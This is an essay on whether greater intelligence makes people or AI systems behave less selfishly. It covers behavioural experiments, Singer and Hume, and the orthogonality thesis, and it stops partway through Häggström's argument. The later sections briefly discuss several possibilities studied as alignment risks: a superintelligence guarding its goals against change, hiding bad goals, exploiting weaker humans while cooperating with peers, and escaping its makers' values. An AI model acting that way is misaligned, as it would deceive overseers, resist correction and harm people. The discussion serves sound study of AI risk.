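# Can more intelligence make people behave better? Arguments that AI could reduce selfishness, and the objections

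## What intelligence, selfishness and status mean here

Moral philosophers have long asked whether intelligence makes people behave better, and artificial intelligence has made the question practical. If people can reason better with AI than on their own, they might foresee the harm they do and avoid it, or find that they have less reason to compete. They might equally become better at getting what they want at other people's expense, and at justifying it to themselves. An experiment from behavioural economics shows how easily people who seem to care about fairness find ways to avoid acting fairly.

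Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let one person in each pair choose between two ways of paying out money. As Spiekermann (2013) describes the experiment in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, option A paid the chooser $6 and an anonymous partner $1, while option B paid each of them $5, and 74% of choosers took B. The experimenters then hid the partner's payments from another group. There was an even chance that these payments had been swapped, so that A paid the partner $5 and B paid $1. The chooser's own pay stayed the same, and choosers could click a button for free to see which case applied. Of these choosers, 44% never clicked, and 86% of the non-clickers took the extra dollar. Among those who clicked and found the original payments, only 25% chose selfishly.

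The result is robust. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this type with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when experimenters gave it to them. How to interpret this is less settled. Spiekermann points to a milder reading, on which some people sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain of the harm. That may be so, but the belief also saves them a dollar, which is a reason for some suspicion. Nobody in the original account measured the participants' intelligence, so the experiment leaves open whether more intelligent people would click more often or find better reasons not to.

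### The terms

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions and condenses them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It also reprints a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Neither definition specifies which goals the agent has. The psychologist Cyril Burt went further and called intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Another psychologist in the collection, Stoddard, instead made "social value" a mark of intelligent activity. Adopting his definition would partly answer this report's question before any evidence was considered. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and find means to ends, and in studies of people it means a score on cognitive tests. This definition leaves open whether intelligent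 agents tend to have better ends.

Self-interested behaviour is acting for one's own gain when others lose something by it or end up worse off than they could have been. Meeting one's own needs without affecting others, such as by eating lunch, does not count. Prosocial behaviour is harder to define. *Prosocial behavior and altruism* (Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann, 2021) found that only 70 of 273 psychology articles on the subject defined their central term. Those definitions disagree over whether the intention to help, the actual benefit or society's approval matters. Here, prosocial behaviour means acts that benefit others and require giving something up, whatever the motive.

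Selfish motives can produce agreeable conduct. Pfattheicher and colleagues give the example of an employee who compliments a superior in the hope of promotion. The compliment pleases the superior, but the employee's ultimate goal is to advance their own career. Similarly, a far-sighted egoist may cooperate for years because they benefit from it. So a finding that intelligent people cooperate more does not by itself show that they care more about others.

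Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards the conclusion one wants rather than the one the evidence supports. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, contrasts people who want an accurate answer with people who want a particular answer. The second group search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion they want, and do not notice that they have used only part of what they know. But Kunda argues that they also try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and drop the conclusion if they cannot. How much this limits them depends on how well they reason. A better reasoner might build a case where a worse one would have to give up, or might notice the flaw in it sooner.

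Spiekermann also describes an experiment by the economist James Konow, in which pairs of participants folded ten letters each. Konow credited the member who would later divide the joint earnings with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and he told everyone that the rates were arbitrary. The dividers kept 59% on average, which plain greed could explain. But Konow then asked them to divide the earnings of two strangers in the same position, with no money at stake for themselves, and on average they still favoured the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' earnings equally. Some of the dividers had apparently convinced themselves of a rule of fairness that suited them, although Spiekermann allows that they may just have identified with the stranger who had the higher rate, as they had.

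People can also adjust their idea of what others think is fair. Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez had one player propose how to divide $10 with another. If the other player rejected the proposal, both got nothing. The proposer could offer an even split, an $8–$2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss was called fair by 81% of proposers but only 51% of receivers. Proposers also guessed that 76% of receivers would approve of it, while the receivers' own average guess was 46%.

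Status is how highly others regard a person compared with other people. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), a review of the psychological literature, defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people grant, and distinguishes it from power and financial success. There is some experimental evidence that status is relative. In a laboratory study with 226 participants, *Striving for superiority* found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. Seeking status is not the same as being selfish in the sense above, since a donor who wants admiration may give away a great deal. But it does put people in competition, because one person can rise in the ranking only if someone else falls.

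### Four routes from intelligence to conduct

More intelligence could change what the person in front of the button does in several quite different ways.

- She may see more clearly what is right, for instance that declining to look is no excuse.
- She may come to want it, and care what happens to the partner.
- Her circumstances may change so that selfishness pays less: the partner can now repay her in kind, or she is so well off that a dollar means nothing to her.
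- An AI system may advise her to click, or make the choice on her behalf.

Studies of moral hypocrisy show why we should distinguish seeing what is right from wanting to do it. In *In a Very Different Voice*, Daniel Batson's group asked people to assign a pleasant task and a dull one between themselves and someone else, and suggested a coin flip as a moral way to decide. Ten of 20 participants flipped the coin, and nine of those ten ended up with the pleasant task, which would happen only about once in a hundred tries with a fair coin. They evidently knew what a fair procedure looked like, but it is less clear whether they knew they had cheated. *Moral hypocrisy*, a later set of three studies, found that people would let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, and took this as a sign that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. The philosopher Sie (2015) instead interprets Batson's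 results as showing that people may care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives. If she is right, clearer thinking could do some good by removing the self-deception, but hypocrites who already know what they are doing lack no insight that intelligence could supply.

Each of the four main views in the debate depends on different routes. The view that greater intelligence makes agents more moral requires both seeing and wanting, because reason has to reveal what is right and the discovery has to motivate the person who makes it.

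Some people think intelligence serves whatever motives an agent already has. They deny that the discovery has to motivate anyone, though they can accept that a clever egoist will behave well when good behavior is rewarded. In discussions of AI, this view appears as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

A third camp agrees that intelligence does not automatically bring good motives and concludes that someone has to train them, in people or in machines. Its members look to AI mainly for advice. The hope that AI could make selfishness and status-seeking pointless depends almost entirely on changing circumstances so that people gain little by grabbing things for themselves, even if their motives stay the same. The obvious difficulty is positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on others having less of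 them or none.

### The games

To tell these routes apart, researchers need to know exactly how much a person would gain by acting selfishly. Economists arrange this by having people play games for real money.

The dictator game is the simplest, and the experiment with the button is a variant of it. One player, the dictator, divides a sum with another player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing, since nobody can punish him. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2025), first published in 2011, is the standard meta-study and covers more than a hundred such experiments. On average, dictators give away about 28% of the money, and about 36% of them give nothing.

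In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because he gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

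Repeating the game can make cooperation the selfish choice. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability p, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − p) in total. A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). The totals are equal at p = 1/2, and cooperation earns more above that. This is how the far-sighted egoist described earlier reasons. He is as selfish as in the single round, and cooperates only because he may meet the other player again. If both players know which round is the last, this reasoning fails. Defection in the last round can't be punished later, so both players will defect then whatever happened before. Cooperating in the round before therefore gains them nothing later, and the same argument applies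 to each earlier round back to the first.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players hold 10 units each and decide, without seeing the others' decisions, how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, whoever contributed. One unit in the pot becomes 1.6 units for the group, and a quarter of that, 0.4, returns to the giver. Each unit given therefore costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three players 0.4 each. In symbols, a player who gives g while the whole group gives G ends with 10 − g + 0.4G. For a player who gives either everything or nothing, the results are these:

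| | The other three give 10 each | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Player gives 0 | 22 | 10 |

In both columns, a player ends up with 6 units more by holding back than by giving. Yet four players who all hold back finish with 10 each, while four who all give finish with 16. This conflict exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. Giving would waste money if the multiplier were below 1, and even an egoist in a group of four would give if it were above 4. Friends who agree to split a restaurant bill equally face a similar problem, since each can order the expensive dish and let the others pay for most of it.

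### What the games can show

Experimenters often use one-shot games between strangers because they remove the egoist's usual reasons for being nice. Someone who understands such a game and still gives is doing so for some reason other than future repayment. Understanding matters when comparing more and less intelligent players, because a player who misreads the rules and contributes everything looks generous in the data. The games also help isolate causes. When Kuang, Dana and Weber changed only whether people knew their partner's pay, fairness dropped.

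Dictator games are much weaker as a measure of how kind a person is, partly because small changes in the options matter. Most of these games let the dictator give or keep money but never take it. Engel found no significant effect of adding an option to take the other player's money, but a reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found a sizeable one, as recorded in FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Some of what looks like generosity may therefore be a reluctance to pick the meanest option available.

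People may also behave differently outside the laboratory. The economists Steven Levitt and John List warned in 2007 that participants are watched by an experimenter, play for unfamiliar stakes and have artificially few options. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested this directly. Participants first reported how often they had done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. On another day they played seven games, including the dictator game and a public goods game with a doubled pot. On a third day, as they left the laboratory, they met one of several staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. Their behaviour in the games did not significantly explain either the help they gave or the good deeds they had reported. The journal version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019),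 kept that conclusion.

Other studies of this kind have had mixed results. More report some correlation than report none, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that journals favour positive findings, and they do not treat their own study as final. Until the question is settled, a result such as "people with higher test scores contribute more" is decent evidence about how people behave in short, anonymous dealings with strangers over small sums. How the same people treat their colleagues or neighbours has to be studied separately.

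## The view that greater intelligence makes agents more moral

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) makes the best-known philosophical argument that reasoning improves people's morals. It concerns people who have to explain themselves because they go on living with those they might cheat, unlike players in a dictator game, who divide the money anonymously and leave without having to justify their choice. Later writers turned the argument into a claim about modern history, and some now apply it to AI.

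### From giving reasons to impartial concern

Singer starts with evolution, which inclined our ancestors to help relatives and return favours long before anyone reasoned about it. Once people could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. Suppose a hunter takes the largest share of the meat and the others ask why. They won't accept "because I want it", since each of them wants it too. He has to offer a reason the whole group could accept, such as "because I took the greatest risk". But this reason applies to anyone who takes the greatest risk. If someone else does so tomorrow, the hunter must give them the largest share or admit that he was making excuses.

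So far, the hunter might be giving reasons only for show, but Singer thinks the habit gradually changes how people see themselves. Someone who looks for reasons that everyone in the group could accept comes to see that, from the group's point of view, his own interests matter no more than his neighbours' similar interests. He can then notice that his group is one among many. If being himself doesn't justify taking more, it is hard to see why belonging to his group would. Singer extends the argument to all of humanity and then to animals that can suffer, concluding that similar interests count equally, whoever has them.

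Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. He retells a story in which Thomas Hobbes opened Euclid's geometry at a theorem he thought impossible, and traced the proof back step by step until he had to believe it. Unlike Hobbes, a person who follows moral reasoning to its conclusion has to give things up. Singer thinks people would do so largely because they feel uncomfortable when they notice that their conduct contradicts their principles. He cites Gunnar Myrdal, the Swedish economist who studied American race relations in the 1940s and described how white Americans struggled to reconcile segregation with their professed belief in equality. That discomfort may well have helped to end segregation. But people can also relieve it by adjusting the principle, as the dividers in Konow's letter-folding experiment apparently did when they settled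 on a rule of fairness that paid them more.

A harder problem is that an egoist's beliefs may contain no inconsistency to make him uncomfortable. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick explained why in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). If an egoist claims that his happiness is good in itself, so that everyone has reason to promote it, he has to grant that other people's happiness is good in the same way and that he should promote theirs too. But he can claim instead that he has reason to pursue his happiness and you have reason to pursue yours. This rule treats everyone alike, and he can follow it without contradicting himself. Likewise, even if the chooser who declined to click the button is selfish, she can say without contradicting herself that anyone in her seat should take the extra dollar, and that she would expect no better from her partner.

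Sidgwick was unhappy with this result. He thought self-interest and impartial benevolence were both rational, and he could not find an argument to settle conflicts between them. Singer returned to the problem with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that natural selection would have made self-interest seem obviously rational to us whether or not it is, but would probably not have made us regard a stranger's good as equal to our own. They conclude that we should trust the intuition behind egoism less. Even if they are right, an egoist who now has a reason to doubt his principle may still have no desire to help others.

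Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs and his preferences are consistent, yet most people would call him irrational. If they are right, people's desires can be irrational, not just how they pursue them, and selfishness might be a less obvious example. But this man could be as good at learning, drawing inferences and planning as anyone else. One could stretch the word "intelligence" to cover whatever he lacks, though the conclusion would then follow from the choice of words, as with Stoddard's definition.

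### The historical argument

Singer shows at most where reasoning could lead people. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it has already led them a good part of the way. He relied on the Flynn effect, named after James Flynn, who documented it. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade over most of the twentieth century. At that rate, someone with an average score of 100 at the end of the century would have scored about 130 by the standards of its beginning. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, such as completing a pattern of shapes, and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn attributed the rise to schooling and modern work rather than to people being born with better brains. He thought these had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to take hypothetical questions seriously.

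Flynn used to illustrate the moral side of this with his father, who was born in 1885 and had some racial prejudices. When Flynn asked how he would feel if he woke up one morning and was black, his father replied that this was the dumbest thing his son had ever said, since nobody had ever woken up black. Singer's argument would not persuade a man who refuses to imagine changing places with someone. Pinker suggested that as more people learned to think hypothetically, they found cruelty harder to justify, and he called the result a moral Flynn effect. He thought stronger states, trade, the growing influence of women and wider sympathy with strangers also mattered.

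J. Storrs Hall argued in his book *Beyond AI* that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AI systems will therefore grow better and wiser than us. Liam Robins, a mathematics student, gave a simple version of the argument in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira. He said that less intelligent animals seem to pursue only their immediate interests, while early human societies cared about family and tribe, and later ones developed moral rules that apply to everyone. If intelligence kept increasing, moral agreement might increase with it. Robins also suggested that a mind that really understood what suffering feels like might conclude that sentient beings should be treated well. He gave the view a 30% chance of being right.

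The economist Scott Sumner is a more prominent defender. He discussed the subject with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares at a conference in 2025, then with Shapira on Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that Sumner sees a pattern of greater intelligence making agents more ethical, and is cautiously optimistic that it will continue when AI systems become smarter than humans. In a second post, McCluskey writes that Sumner follows the American philosopher Richard Rorty rather than basing his view on moral facts that exist independently of people. McCluskey takes this to mean that moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on society and history.

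In his 2023 post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that education "hasn't merely improved humans' abilities to achieve their goals; it's also improved their goals", and he cites the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. If intelligence and goals were independent, he says, we should want people who don't share our values to stay ignorant. Because he thinks knowledge is a means of moral improvement, he rejects the orthogonality thesis in its practical form. He grants that a superintelligence could master all of moral philosophy and still care only about making paperclips, but denies that this would happen easily.

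Taken together, these writers need three premises:

1. Intelligence and moral conduct have risen together.
2. The rise in intelligence helped to cause the rise in moral conduct.
3. The same relation will hold for minds far more intelligent than ours, including ones that are built differently.

### Whether the moral circle has grown

Much of the support for the idea of moral progress comes from the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Narrowing Circle*, objects that this view overlooks those whom modern societies have excluded. Ancient Greeks and Romans treated gods as beings with wishes and property, and consulted them on matters of state. They also honoured the dead, whereas modern Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. Medieval courts tried rats and insects and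 sometimes acquitted them, while modern farms treat animals as raw material. Some practices have come and gone, such as judicial torture, which spread in northern Europe under Roman rule, receded, and returned with the revival of Roman law before modern states abandoned it.

Defenders of progress will reply that gods do not exist and that the dead cannot be hurt. This seems right, but Gwern uses an example from C. S. Lewis to point out that the same reasoning applies to apparent moral gains. We no longer execute witches because we no longer believe in them. If we thought our neighbours were killing people with powers from the devil, we might well want them executed. Lewis concluded that giving up witch trials was an advance in knowledge, not in morals. The difference hardly matters, though, to people who would otherwise have been accused of witchcraft. Better knowledge can prevent a great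 deal of cruelty without changing people's motives, so intelligence could improve conduct even if Gwern and Lewis are right about this case, though it would not follow that more intelligent people care more about others.

In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, a summary of his own paper reposted by Grilo (2026), the philosopher Rafael Ruiz argues that a bigger circle is not always better either, because societies can make moral progress by caring less about sacred objects or the honour of the tribe. He also distinguishes the circle's width, meaning who counts, from its depth, meaning how much they count. Two societies could therefore include the same beings but treat them very differently. Few societies have regarded women as having no moral standing, so much of the progress in their treatment came from giving more weight to people already inside the circle. On Singer's view, similar interests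 get equal weight everywhere in the circle, but most people give less weight to strangers than to family, and less again to animals.

McCluskey observes that we measure the moral circle by our present moral standards, so the trend would look about as good if we had merely been following fashions. A medieval monk who judged the previous thousand years by his own standards would probably have found an upward trend too, as Europe became Christian. This is a serious problem for grand claims about moral progress, but it does not affect all the evidence. Homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, which the monk would presumably also have considered an improvement. The abolition of legal slavery also looks like an improvement by any standard that takes the slaves' views into account. So the treatment of human beings has improved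 in important respects, although unevenly. The treatment of farm animals has probably become worse, at least judging by how many live in close confinement, and this happened in the century when test scores rose fastest.

### How much intelligence contributed

The timing only partly fits the argument. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, and several European states had abolished judicial torture before then. Psychologists developed the first practical intelligence tests about a century later, so nobody can show that a rise in measured intelligence came before these reforms. Pinker himself attributes much of the earlier change to the spread of reading and debate. The case for a moral Flynn effect is stronger for the decades after 1945, but people were also becoming much richer and safer then, and more of them lived in democracies.

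Some of Pinker's own evidence suggests that individual intelligence was not the main cause of moral progress. To show how backward moral opinion was until recently, he lists educated statesmen with crudely racist views, including Woodrow Wilson. Wilson had a doctorate and had been president of Princeton, and his administration segregated federal offices. He was probably intelligent enough to imagine changing places with a black clerk, but probably few people whose opinion he valued ever pressed him to do so. That fits Singer's starting point quite well, since his hunter reasons impartially because the others demand it. But it means that a society may improve without anyone becoming more intelligent, when more people are in a position to demand reasons. Ruiz likewise counts anti-discrimination law and protection for whistleblowers as moral progress, because they make good conduct reliable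 where it once took heroism.

Gwern suggests that modern people may simply face easier choices. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but it has two friendly neighbours, an ocean on either side and no realistic prospect of invasion. He suspects that its restraint would vanish under a real threat. McCluskey makes a similar point about wealth. He says most people know that factory-farmed chickens suffer, and that their reactions seem to depend mainly on cost. His impression is that growing intelligence has not made people treat animals more ethically, while growing wealth has done so weakly. He presents no data, and he may overstate even this weak effect of wealth, since people tend to eat more meat as they become richer. Factory farming is still a difficult case for anyone who credits intelligence with moral progress, because keeping so many chickens so cheaply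 took considerable ingenuity.

Aaronson takes his historical evidence from the Second World War. He claims that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly second-raters, and that first-rate scientists such as Max Planck and David Hilbert despised Hitler's ideology. He names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He calls the war a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, and believes that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted more intelligent people. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, also introduces the question with the physicists of that period.

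A list of brilliant people who sided with the Allies is weaker evidence than it sounds that intelligence makes people more moral. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, campaigned for the Nazis and against "Jewish physics". Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. A proper test would compare the share of Nazi supporters among leading scientists with the share among other Germans of similar background. The list is also skewed, because many of the brilliant people on the Allied side were Jewish refugees whom the Nazis had driven out of their jobs, and they did not need exceptional moral insight to oppose Hitler. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, whose army did much of the fighting.

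His argument about education has a different weakness. Education could make people more moral without improving every possible mind. Most pupils already have some sympathy for others, which a good teacher can direct towards people they had not thought about. A reader commenting on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post that quotes Aaronson, said that many failures to cooperate come from stupidity and not just malice. Education could reduce those failures without changing anyone's goals. The same reader was surprised that academics believe college makes students more ethical, and thought the idea worth testing. Studies that compare people's test scores with how much they give are one way to start, and are more useful here than anecdotes about physicists.

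### Beyond the human range

Even if more intelligent people do behave better, that is a finding about only one species. Robins estimated that at least 95% of the smartest people are generally decent, and proposed that, if moral realism is true, there is a similar chance that a superintelligent AI would do what it knows to be right. But nearly all of those people also grew up depending on others and have ordinary human emotions. If intelligence mainly helps people act on a concern for others that they already have, it will be associated with good conduct among humans but won't improve the conduct of a mind without that concern. One commenter on McCluskey's blog noted that every creature in the supposed trend evolved by competing and cooperating with its own kind, and concluded that the trend offers no reassurance about AI. That seems too strong for systems trained on enormous amounts of human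 writing, which might pick up human concerns along with human knowledge, although the training would then explain much of their good behavior.

Shapira offered intelligent psychopaths as a counterexample. He said that some people are smarter than 99% of the population, enjoy hurting others, and do not come to realise that they were wrong. He explained ordinary morality as a product of evolution in a world where cooperation pays. In a trusting society, a few people can do well by exploiting the rest, but if too many try, trust collapses and the strategy stops working. This would explain why most intelligent people are decent without appealing to moral insight. Robins conceded that his 30% might fall to 20% or even 15%, but he wanted to hear from a more committed defender first.

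As McCluskey reads him, Sumner expects psychopaths to be incapable of empathy because their cognition lacks something. That would make them a weaker counterexample, since they would lack a kind of understanding. McCluskey replies that psychopaths can empathise but usually choose not to unless it serves their goals. If so, they understand well enough but don't care. McCluskey's only source for this is a summary by Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the claim needs better support.

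According to McCluskey, Sumner also makes the bolder claim that an AI that escaped its makers' values might have better ethics than one that kept them. In his example, if Nazis built an AI and failed to align it with their values, it would empathise with Jews more than an AI that shared those values. McCluskey partly agrees, but thinks the result probably depends on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. An AI that noticed a contradiction could use one Nazi principle to correct another. If a set of values were vicious but consistent, there would be no contradiction to correct, and Sidgwick's problem would return on a larger scale. Sumner's claim is also harder to defend because he draws on Rorty. If moral truth depends on a society and its history, superintelligent AI systems with a different history might settle on a different morality.

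In his main reply, McCluskey divides the optimistic view into two claims. The first is that cooperative entities with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world. He gives this a probability of more than 90%, because economic history has so many examples of cooperation making people better off. He is much less confident in the second claim, that these entities will cooperate with humans. He also traces the trend towards cooperation back to the single cells that combined into multicellular organisms. This makes the trend look more impressive, but cells have no moral insight, so cooperation can evidently spread without it.

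The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how an egoist can have reason to cooperate with equals but exploit the weak. With the payoffs used earlier, an egoist does better by cooperating with an equal if the chance p of another round is above 1/2. Now suppose that the other player is too weak to retaliate and has to go on cooperating. A player who always defects then gets 5 points in every round, for an expected total of 5/(1 − p), compared with 3/(1 − p) for a player who cooperates, so defection gives the higher total for every value of p. A farmer is in roughly this position with his hens, which cannot withhold their eggs until he treats them better. Highly intelligent agents could likewise keep their promises to each other but exploit humans, unless they also cared about humans for some other reason.

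People do treat some weaker animals well, and McCluskey looks at cats and dogs for clues. He suspects we are kind to animals partly to show other humans that we are cooperative. Dogs are useful for this, and octopuses are not, because dogs visibly show gratitude and other people notice how we treat them. He sees no obvious reason why superintelligent AI systems would need to send each other such signals. Even if AI systems were kind to us, they might not treat us as we would choose. He compares modern children, whose parents limit where they can wander to keep them safe, to zoo animals, and can easily imagine AI systems treating adults that way.

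Aaronson can accept much of this, because he never claimed that intelligence guarantees good goals. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in contrast to the view that goals and intelligence are at right angles. On his thesis, the two are connected but can be separated with some effort. By 2025 he had become more worried about AI in general. In a post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that others had foreseen more than he had and that he was updating his views. A writer for Forethought, a research organisation, is also hopeful that AI systems will be more virtuous than people, but wants developers to build them to consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. McCluskey thinks that uncertainty about moral trends should keep a sensible person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe below 90%. He says that lowering it to 50% or less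 requires looking at which goals developers are likely to train AI systems to follow.

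## The view that intelligence serves whatever motives it finds

Sidgwick's egoist can follow every step of a moral argument and still have no wish to help anyone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already given a possible explanation in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that reason alone never gives anyone a motive, and that when people seem to master a desire by reasoning, they have really set another desire against it.

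### Hume on reason and desire

Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. One deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total wouldn't interest him otherwise. The other deals with causes and effects. We use it to work out how to get what we want and avoid what we fear, but if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, we won't care that they are connected. On this account, clicking the button in the wiggle-room experiment can change the chooser's decision only if she already cares about her partner or about being fair.

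Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He used "passions" to mean desires and emotions of every kind. He thought they could not be true or false because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent anything. In his view, a desire is therefore unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that won't work. He wrote that someone who makes neither mistake could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without being unreasonable. He says the same in the next sentence about accepting total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so his argument does not favour selfishness.

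Hume did not think that people were thoroughly selfish. He counted benevolence and kindness to children among the calm passions, which stir us so little that we mistake them for reason. If Hume was right, a hunter who thinks it over and shares the meat fairly does so because a calm concern for the others, or for his reputation, outweighs his appetite. More intelligence would help him act on that concern, but it would also help a spiteful man act on his spite.

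On this view, reasoning can still change much of what people want by correcting their beliefs. In Hume's example, a man who wants a piece of fruit loses the desire as soon as someone convinces him that it doesn't taste as good as he thought. If Lewis was right, the witch trials ended in a similar way, because people stopped believing in witches.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that desires represent nothing. Someone who wants to save a drowning child usually sees the child's danger as a reason to act, and that looks like a belief, which could be true or false. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a person who knows he will need something later has a reason to prepare now, even if he feels no desire to. He argued that other people's needs give him reasons in a similar way. Followers of Hume reply that this person must already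 have a general desire for his future to go well. They can always attribute a suitable desire to anyone who acts, which makes their position hard to refute but also means it explains less than it seems to.

### Possible minds and likely minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea to all minds. His orthogonality thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people want for what it buys. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

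The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom thinks that Hume's theory supports the thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, an agent might have stronger desires that outweigh those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Bostrom can also grant that Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because for predicting what a powerful system will do, its planning matters more than whether philosophers would call it rational.

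The claim that highly intelligent minds with bad or pointless goals are possible needs different evidence from the claim that we are likely to get them. For example, if a programmer reverses the way a chess program scores positions, the search that used to find strong moves will look for ways to lose, so skill at searching does not determine the goal. But almost all chess programs are designed to win, because that is what their makers want.

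Bostrom makes clear in a footnote that his thesis is only about what is possible, although elsewhere in the paper he says that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes the thesis to deny only that a very capable system is guaranteed to care about human welfare or the moral good. It concludes only that, if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident before releasing an agent that it will be an exception.

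Critics mostly object to the claim about likelihood, as Aaronson did when he rejected the practical version of the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible, but these are values of survival, not morality, and they can shape a cat's intelligence without making it any kinder to mice.

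*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a stronger objection. Today's language models already understand morality and their users' intentions rather well, so they are less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. This makes one kind of disaster less likely, the kind in stories about paperclip-making machines, which often assume that a superintelligence would take such an instruction literally. But understanding what someone meant helps only if the system also tries to do it, and the paper grants that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

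### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* discusses this gap between understanding and motivation. It responds to two arguments that a superintelligence, an AI vastly more capable than any human, would have good goals.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that a superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence only if superintelligence does not guarantee ethical behavior. People can assess whether their goals are sensible, so an AI that reasons better than people in every field should be able to do the same, and would presumably conclude that turning the universe into paperclips is not worthwhile. The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the world depend on each other. If so, engineers could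 not easily build a system that had one ability without the other.

Dung can accept nearly all of this. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and see that its own goal was morally worthless. But if it wants only paperclips, it will judge a change of goal by how many paperclips result, and an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares this to playing in a football team. If you want your team to win, you have a reason to keep that desire, because without it you might join the other side.

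People do change their final goals. Dung replies that our most basic ones, such as getting food and air, hardly change, and that AI systems may differ from us anyway. But the goals that matter for selfishness are less fixed than those. A man may come to love his stepchildren even though nothing he wanted beforehand gave him a reason to. Dung's argument shows that an agent would usually not choose to change its goals, but experience might change them anyway. Bostrom adds that an agent would sometimes choose to change them. For instance, if others can inspect its goals, it may gain by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake, because they will then trust it.

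Dung takes the second argument from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. It tries to close the gap between knowing and caring with three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Agents can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

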